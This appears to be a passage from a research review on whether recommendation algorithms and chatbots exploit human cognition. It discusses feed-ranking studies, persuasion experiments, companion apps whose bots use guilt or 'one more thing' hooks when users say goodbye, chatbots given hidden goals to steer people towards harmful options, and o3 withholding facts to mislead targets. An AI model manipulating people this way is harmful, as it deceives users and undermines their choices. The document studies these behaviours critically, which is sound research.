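Milli and colleagues separated the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of whom people follow. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Because everyone rated tweets from both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. The study measured what the algorithm selected and how people reacted at the time. It provides no evidence about lasting changes, because nobody was assigned to use one feed or the other over time.

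The algorithm selected more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, and participants felt worse about that side after reading them. They also reported feeling happier, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. The researchers had expected the algorithm's selections to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since a company would want its users to enjoy coming back.

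For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, even though Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Kleinberg and his co-authors describe this kind of gap between behaviour and considered wishes. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets people said they wanted, it was less angry and hostile, but may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's politics.

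*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an earlier version of the study, includes counts for individual accounts. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, while the next most promoted account gained 144 appearances. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times in the ranked feeds and the *New York Times* 394 fewer, perhaps partly because news outlets post often, which helps them in a chronological feed. The counts can't show whether the algorithm had learned how much reaction Musk's posts get or someone had adjusted the ranking by hand.

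In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the ranking with the values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts by the values expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. They then compared the order of importance each person gave to 19 values with the order in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched, and −1 that one reversed the other.

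The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted within those posts. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, with a correlation of −0.23, compared with −0.04 among Republicans. In a second sample, the correlation among Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers suspect that arguments are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less closely, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. X's algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of participants' reactions, but if all the others had been likes, a weight of 27 would give replies about two-thirds of the total weight. An algorithm with those weights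 would respond to an angry reply by showing the user more posts likely to anger them.

This explanation fits the data, but the researchers haven't tested it by experiment. Their records of individual behaviour contain 961 reactions from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. If the explanation is right, the algorithm exploits the fairly simple operating rule that people reply to posts they object to.

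Vulnerable users may be at greater risk. Lerman describes evidence from short-video platforms that recommendation algorithms show more videos about extreme dieting to people at risk of eating disorders. This resembles the targeting that Williams et al. produced in simulation. But people at risk may also look for such videos or linger on them, so the evidence doesn't show that the algorithm made anyone's condition worse. It is still a reason for companies not to assume that giving people more of what they watch is harmless.

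Companies also have some reason to avoid exploiting users. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that ranking posts partly by users' survey answers can increase the share of users who stay. Many platforms already do this, but they still rely mainly on engagement, partly because users click far more often than they answer surveys.

### Whether designers or algorithms are responsible

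People invented autoplay and endless scrolling and decided to put them into apps. One could object that designers exploit users and the software only carries out their plans, and this is true of these features. Autoplay, like a slot machine, exploits a weakness that people already knew about, so its success is not evidence that software can discover one for itself.

Both ranking studies compared posts from the same platform, so autoplay and endless scrolling can't explain why the ranked posts were more hostile or less in keeping with people's values. Nobody at Twitter had to decide to promote hostility for this to happen. Engineers chose to reward replies heavily, and could have chosen a lower weight, but the algorithm found the posts that served that objective.

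The effect of a feature also depends on the content the algorithm selects. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that autoplay will do more harm with videos that appeal mainly to impulse than with videos people are glad to have watched. They compare autoplay to a host who keeps refilling a bowl. The refilling matters more if the bowl contains crisps than if it contains salad. A designer who adds autoplay may not know which kind of video the ranking will favour a year later.

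A company can still be to blame for manipulation it didn't intend. Companies may also know more than they admit. Rathje and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Facebook research team warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness".

Court cases are a poor guide to what algorithms have learned. A court can hold a company liable for a harmful product without deciding how much of the harm came from features people designed and how much from strategies an algorithm found. Even a clear verdict in the social media addiction trials of 2026 would not settle that question.

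## Whether chatbots persuade by exploiting weaknesses of reasoning

A chatbot can change someone's mind without exploiting any weakness in how they think. Someone who opposes a new tram line might support it after learning that it would cut 20 minutes from their commute, which is a good reason to reconsider. If the chatbot instead made them feel guilty about driving, or listed so many benefits that they gave up checking them, the same change of opinion would be closer to manipulation. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only how far opinions move.

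### How far chatbots change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

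On average, these conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised it by 11.8 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent further than reading a single 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

In a follow-up project, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies that the human persuaders would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research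 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points above control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The AI was also better than human persuaders at changing the minds of people who initially disagreed. It persuaded 48 per cent of them, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of humans.

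In the last experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

Most of this influence had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments give strong evidence that AI can change opinions in text conversations, but one conversation has little effect months later. People outside a paid study may also be unwilling to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

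### What makes them persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, raised agreement by 8.3 points. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points, the most of the eight. Two methods from persuasion research did worse than the simplest instructions: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

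This result counts against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through psychological technique. But the two methods that failed were listening to someone and appealing to what they care about, which can both be respectable. Neither clearly exploits a weakness, so we can infer little from their failure about fear, flattery or false urgency.

The researchers also counted the verifiable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.3 points per claim. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said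 they had learned less. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much.

The restriction changed the AI's speed, the length of its replies and the number of its claims together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The AI had been 4.2 points more persuasive with 37 claims than with 12. If the same proportional increase in claims always added the same number of points, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or made better use of each one.

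Personal tailoring added little to persuasion. The 2025 team gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on that information plus facts such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites a conflicting result from Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that AI messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

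Both results could be right. A chatbot with no information about someone can still answer the objections they raise, so a profile may add less to a conversation than to a single message. The 2025 experiments also didn't give any model years of records of a person's behaviour, which a large platform might have. They show that a short profile is of little use in a political conversation, but they don't rule out other kinds of tailoring.

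One method in the 2025 study closely resembles the adversaries in the laboratory games. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but it helped commercial models much less.

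Nobody told this system which techniques to use, so its choices are informative. The replies it chose contained only about 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rate may be higher for these models, but the system probably also selected for something besides the number of claims. That could have been clearer arguments, better examples, or an appeal to some bias.

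### The cost in accuracy

Automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate, but the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. A participant would therefore have read roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate under other instructions.

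False claims may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information, and found no significant gain in persuasion. The test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive, which is stronger evidence.

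Even so, anyone who changed their mind because of a false claim was misled. A chatbot can deceive people who reason well, because good reasoning from a false statement often leads to a false conclusion.

### When researchers ask for manipulation

Researchers can see what manipulative tactics add by giving two chatbots the same hidden goal and telling only one to use such tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 233 people. Participants considered imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or facing criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three agents built on GPT-4o.

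The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third agent had the same goal and a list of established tactics, including charm, guilt and urgency. In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the manipulative agent and 59.6 per cent with the agent that had the list. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3 and 41.5 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for the neutral agent. For the neutral agent in the financial situations, the paper gives 28.3 per cent in one place and 35.8 per cent in another, both far below the other two agents' figures.

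The tactics therefore added nothing to the effect of the hidden goal on this measure. With the tactics, people's ratings changed more in the financial situations but less in the emotional ones. The study had only about 39 people in each of six groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

However, Sabour and colleagues gave the manipulative agent each person's personality scores as well as a goal, and told it to consider their emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. It could have worked out many of the listed tactics for itself. Participants were also choosing among invented products without brand names, so they had little information except the agent's advice. They may simply have trusted an adviser that seemed to be on their side. Such trust is usually a sensible shortcut, but an adviser with a hidden goal can exploit it without using any other technique.

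*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a much larger test by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

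An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies about policy when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion on a policy, agreed to sign a petition or gave up part of a bonus. The tactics increased persuasion in a few of the other comparisons, making people more likely to strengthen an existing leaning in the investment task and to switch to the other supplement in the health task.

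People changed their opinions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show which tactics work. The model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

Both studies suggest that asking a chatbot to use well-known manipulative tactics usually makes it little more persuasive. This is some evidence against the claim that AI can easily exploit people's weaknesses through conversation. It is weaker evidence about systems trained on what changes people's behaviour, because they could find tactics no one has identified and learn when to use them.

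### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Emotional messages had a clearer effect when the aim was to keep someone talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, they had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

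The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an experimental companion for 15 minutes. After each person said goodbye, the companion sent one of six scripted messages. People who received a friendly farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four replies, including one that begged the user not to leave and one in which the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, also kept people longer than the farewell did.

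Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people answered the other messages. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. Many people answered politely while still trying to leave, and in a sample of those who replied, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to go.

These replies gave people no reason to stay that they could evaluate, so information clearly wasn't what kept them there. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A friendly farewell ends a conversation, while "one more thing" invites an answer, and people may reply to any unfinished remark. A better comparison would have been an ordinary question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder tomorrow. If people had answered it just as often, the study would mostly have measured the habit of taking turns in conversation. An app could still exploit that habit, but the effect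 would depend less on emotion than the messages suggest.

A second experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. Both experiments used scripted messages and measured minutes, not lasting attachment. The audit can't show whether the apps' replies came from a designer's instructions, romantic fiction in the training data, or training on user approval.

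### Information or overload

Evidence on political persuasion suggests that chatbots succeed mostly by giving people information. They persuaded best when instructed to use facts, tailoring their arguments to each person added little, and participants felt they had learned something. If this is right, an AI can beat a champion debater because it knows more and writes faster, without finding any flaw in how people think. That would weaken the claim that narrow systems exploit human cognition, at least in conversations about politics. Chatbots might still be dishonest, but people could reduce that problem by demanding accurate information.

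The same results also fit the explanation that the AI exploits limited attention by making more claims than anyone can evaluate, even though each one looks like an honest argument. At full speed, the AI made between five and six claims in each reply. Checking all 37 claims at two minutes each would take over an hour, while the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who can't check the claims may conclude that a position with so many claims supporting it is probably right. This heuristic fails when the claims are weak or false.

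Some findings by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that chatbots may persuade by overloading people with claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers also cite work in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and work in which it persuaded people to accept them, so persuasive information doesn't necessarily lead people towards the truth.

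None of this proves that people were reasoning badly. A careful person who cannot check a plausible false claim should give it as much weight as a plausible true one. The persistence of the effects is also slight evidence against overload. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, but about 14 per cent of the AI's original effect remained after several months, compared with 5 per cent for human persuaders. Both figures are uncertain because so little of either effect was left.

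A third possibility is that only one or two claims matter to each person. An AI that makes 37 claims is more likely to include them than a debater who makes four or five. Making many claims would then have the same effect as tailoring the argument to each person. Whether that is manipulation depends on which claim persuades them. The saving in travel time is a good reason to support the tram, but an impressive statistic that the person can't check is not.

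Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment could, by varying the number of claims separately from their quality. Independent judges would first rate how strongly each of a large set of true claims supports a policy. One group of participants would then read 12 strong claims, a second would read the same 12 plus 25 trivial ones, and a third would read 37 strong ones. Neutral text would keep the messages equally long, and all would arrive at the same speed. Half of each group would give their final opinion immediately, while the other half would first have plenty of time and a link to the evidence for each claim.

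If people respond to information, the trivial claims should add almost nothing, and the 37 strong claims should keep their advantage when people can check them. If people treat the number of claims as a sign of a good case, the trivial claims should persuade nearly as well as strong ones until people have time to look at them closely. Another group could choose which aspects of the policy to discuss and then read 12 strong claims about those. If they changed their minds as much as people who read 37, that would suggest that a larger number of claims persuades mainly because it is more likely to include the ones that matter to each person.

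## Whether exploiting cognition requires general intelligence

The learner model that simulated players in the two-square game had at most ten units, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A chatbot that can argue about hundreds of political issues is harder to classify. The claim is that systems like these can exploit people before AI reaches general intelligence, but in autumn 2026 people disagreed about whether it already had.

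### Competing definitions of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and visual processing, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. On tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage would still earn nine points for its speed, although it may not be generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions.

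ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when the software around it also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

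A third view is that AGI arrived several years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that breadth and level of ability are separate. In his examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading.

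These differences explain much of the argument over Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at its launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he didn't define AGI, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra fell short of the conventional definitions. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while conceding that its learning lasts only for a session. From much the same evidence, it says, the AGI Society concluded that what has been published doesn't yet show AGI.

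More test results may not settle whether current AI systems count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that they do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim, given evidence from 2024 and 2025. The others measure different things, such as how efficiently a system learns, so higher scores on the same tasks wouldn't satisfy them.

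The table shows what this does to the timing of two experiments from earlier sections.

| What general intelligence means | Status | Game adversaries of 2020 | Persuasive chatbots of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Reached by 2023 | Before | After |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 at 57% in 2025 | Before | Before |
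| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not claimed for Astra in 2026 | Before | Before |

The adversaries came before general intelligence under every definition, but the chatbots did so only under the two more demanding ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a machine would have to reproduce. If so, every AI system comes before AGI, and the word "before" adds nothing to the claim. The same argument would count against the claim's strong form, since a machine that can't adequately model human minds is unlikely to find general rules for steering them.

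The date at which AI reaches general intelligence depends on the definition, so a more useful question is which abilities a system needs in order to exploit people, and whether it can have those without the rest. For example, GPT-5's score of zero on long-term memory keeps it well short of AGI on Hendrycks's definition. But a video app can store years of a viewer's history in an ordinary database, and its ranking program can look that history up without being able to form memories itself.

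### How large a model has to be

Oh and Gobet trained their fourteen models, which ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, partly to find out whether predicting human choices requires a 70-billion-parameter model like Centaur. They used Psych-101 to train every model and separately varied the number of participants and the size of the adapters, the small sets of added parameters that fine-tuning adjusts.

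An adapter's size depends on its rank. The example adapter described earlier has a rank of 8 and contains 16,000 numbers. At a rank of 32, it would contain 64,000. The larger the adapter, the smaller the model that could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments.

| Adapter rank | Model size needed to match Centaur |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion |
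| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or 64 | 0.6 billion |

A model with less than 1 per cent of Centaur's parameters was therefore enough. The comparison slightly favours the small models, because the reproduction of Centaur stored its original parameters less precisely. Training on human choices mattered much more than size. At a rank of 16, this training improved the 0.6-billion-parameter model's negative log-likelihood from 0.731 to 0.528, which means the typical probability the model gave to people's actual choices rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter model scored only 0.019 better after the same training. Each training run took between 3 and 49 hours on a single graphics processor, so a fairly small company that has the records could make this kind of prediction.

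Model size mattered much more in experiments that were not in the models' training data. Oh and Gobet tested the models on eighteen such experiments and compared eight Qwen and Llama models that could read equally long records.

| | Familiar experiments | Unfamiliar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the eight models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Benefit of a tenfold larger Qwen model, before training on choices | 0.062 | 0.118 |
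| The same, after training | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Benefit of a tenfold larger Llama model, before training on choices | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| The same, after training | 0.026 | 0.172 |

The score levels in the two columns aren't comparable, so they don't show that the models did far worse on unfamiliar experiments. The two sets contain different tasks, which may differ in the number of options and in how random people's choices are. For example, a score of 0.79 is worse than guessing when there are two options but much better than guessing when there are four. The gap between the best and worst models can be compared, and it was nearly nine times as wide on the unfamiliar experiments.

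Part of that difference comes from the experiments themselves, because larger models already had a bigger advantage on the unfamiliar set before any training on choices. A fairer comparison is the share of the advantage that remained after training. In the Qwen family, about 23 per cent remained on familiar experiments and 88 per cent on unfamiliar ones. In the Llama family, the figures were 15 and 84 per cent. Training on records of people's choices can therefore largely make up for a model's smaller size when it will face the same kinds of task again, but not when the tasks are new.

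This doesn't show that new tasks require general intelligence. The best model in the test had 14 billion parameters and was far from general intelligence by most definitions. A small model might do well if its training data covered more kinds of task. Oh and Gobet varied how many participants the models learned from but always included all 160 experiments, so they couldn't measure the benefit of task variety. They also tested only prediction, not steering.

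### Persuasion and model size

If persuasion depended on general intelligence, larger language models should be much more persuasive than smaller ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested this with 720 short messages on ten American political issues. Twenty-four models wrote the messages, and 25,982 people took part. The benefit of size followed a logarithm:

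gain in percentage points = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, whether the model grew from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion, so each further point requires many more parameters than the last. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

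The researchers also scored the messages for whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they controlled for these scores, model size no longer had a significant effect. The larger models may have been more persuasive simply because they more reliably did what the researchers had asked, and the strongest models already had perfect scores. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that a model needs basic competence with language to write persuasively and that further ability adds little.

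In their 2025 experiments on conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. Ten times as much computation added 1.59 points on average. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, which is the cleaner comparison. Among models that companies had finished training by their own methods, the gain was 0.32 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

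Differences in later training had larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed between the two versions, and the later training may have made GPT-4o better at many things. If so, the result doesn't show that a developer can make a model more persuasive without improving its other abilities.

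When the team added the model that picks the most promising reply, the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and his co-authors warn that people with little computing power could use the method to build highly persuasive systems. However, the model that chose the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small system can be this persuasive. Someone would have to repeat it with a small model in both roles to find out.

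### Persuading someone without working out what they think

Manipulation might seem to require theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion depends on it. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target starts with only some of the facts. Two particular further facts will make the persuader's proposal look best, but a target who learns everything will prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then decide which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

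At first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. When persuaders had to find out what the program knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded in 6 per cent of games, no better than chance, and people succeeded in 29 per cent. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. When the researchers showed persuaders what the program knew and valued, o3 succeeded in 65 per cent of games and people in 22 per cent.

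The researchers then replaced the program with people, who were paid for choosing the proposal that best fitted a set of values the researchers had given them. When the target's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of games and human persuaders in 34 per cent. The samples were small and the difference between o3 and the humans could be random variation, but o3 now clearly did far better than chance. It persuaded people to choose a proposal that, by design, was not the best one for them.

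Moore and his co-authors suggest that o3 succeeded because it used rhetoric and people are cooperative. People may also have volunteered what they cared about. Either way, a system that couldn't plan around a silent, unemotional target could still mislead ordinary people, so some kinds of manipulation don't require broad skill at modelling minds. The failure with the program is harder to interpret because it may reflect poor planning or record-keeping rather than a lack of theory of mind, and because o3 dates from April 2025.

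### Closed and open settings

Most of the successful steering in the earlier experiments took place in closed settings. In a closed setting, the options stay the same, the system controls or observes most of what affects the choice, and it quickly learns the result of each attempt. The two-square game is closed in this sense. Someone deciding whether to change careers is in an open setting, because new options appear, friends give advice and the consequences take years. (The distinction has nothing to do with closed-loop and open-loop adversaries, either of which could operate in either setting.)

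Exploiting people in a closed setting needs only data and feedback, because each attempt closely resembles the last and a system can repeat whatever worked without any information about why it worked. This is why a ten-unit network was enough to model the players in the two-square game, and a program with twenty stored numbers could select a reminder that makes people feel guilty.

A system that moves to a new setting loses this advantage, because its records describe the old one. Size helps, as Oh and Gobet found, but a company can also collect new records for each product and train another narrow program on them. Retraining this way works for frequent choices such as which video to watch, but much less well for rare ones such as taking out a mortgage.

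Long campaigns are also difficult because they provide few chances to learn. A company that tests a new headline every hour gets 8,760 rounds of feedback a year, while one that tries to change people's opinions over three months gets four. Running the campaign on a million people at once would make each result more precise, but it wouldn't add more rounds. The company would therefore need a plan that was nearly right from the start, which requires a model of people that stays accurate over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did plan over 30 posts, but it was trained on simulated users who behaved exactly like those it was later tested on. Centaur's unaided play suggests that simulating real people for that long is much harder.

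People who suspect manipulation respond to the suspected motive as well as to the offer. A generous first repayment in the trust game encourages most investors, but it might put off one who has seen the trick before. To deal with wary people, a system needs either many records of how they behave or a way to infer what they believe about the system. Like Moore's program, wary people may not volunteer information, but they would be less likely than the program to answer truthfully or believe everything the system told them.

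Newer systems may be better at all of this. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and plan ahead, and Astra did so in fewer actions than people. A manipulator would need these abilities, among others, in an open setting. But the games respond in the same way every time, whereas a person who has fallen for a trick once may not fall for it again. ARC Prize's results therefore show that a system can learn unfamiliar rules quickly before experts agree to call it AGI, but they don't show that it can quickly learn how a suspicious person responds.

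### Whether slot machines already prove the point

Slot machines and advertisements exploited people long before machine learning existed, so one could object that the claim is nothing new and that exploitation obviously doesn't require an intelligent machine. The objection is right about the effect, since software that merely biases some choices in some settings does what a well-designed shop window does.

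People found the weaknesses that slot machines and autoplay exploit. A slot machine therefore shows that *applying* a rule of cognition takes no intelligence, but not that *finding* one takes none. The further claim is that software can also find these rules, and can do so separately for each product or person at little cost.

How strongly the evidence supports the claim depends on how much of the work people did. The game adversary learned on its own to hide rewards, and Twitter's ranking algorithm found the posts that drew reactions, but people had set both objectives. In an open setting, people would also have to notice when the objective no longer made sense or the old method had stopped working, because neither of these narrow systems could have done that.

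### Whether a broad exploiter would already be general

A system that could exploit most people in most situations might need to understand so much about language, motives and everyday life that it would already be generally intelligent. If so, the strong form of the claim, that such a system could exist before general intelligence, would contradict itself.

On Hendrycks's definition, an AI system could exploit human cognition without being generally intelligent. A chatbot with full marks for everything except mathematics, vision and hearing would score 70 per cent, and those three gaps would hardly limit its ability to manipulate people by text. On ARC Prize's definition, an expert manipulator could fall short of general intelligence because it was slow to learn chess or bookkeeping. The objection that manipulation requires general intelligence is strongest on Agüera y Arcas's view, which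 already counts any system that can hold an open-ended conversation as general. On that view, the claim that AI could exploit cognition before reaching general intelligence is wrong about the timing, but people have no less reason to worry about manipulation.

The contradiction also depends on treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to use five levels of generality instead, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. Only the highest level covers every cognitive task that people can do. A broad manipulator could be at a middle level, much more general than a chess program but below the highest level.

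The abilities may be hard to separate in practice, even if their definitions are distinct. Developers don't usually train one language model to understand people and another to do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas's view that mastering language leads to an ever wider range of abilities also supports Ginis and Klein's expectation that a broad manipulator would arrive only shortly before general intelligence, if at all.

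A company could also influence people broadly without building a broad system. It might use one program to choose headlines, another to time reminders and a third to set prices, each trained on its own records. None would be general by any of these definitions. But an engineer would have to notice when a lesson learned from headlines also applied to prices, so the company would still be relying on human general intelligence.

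## How such manipulation could be detected

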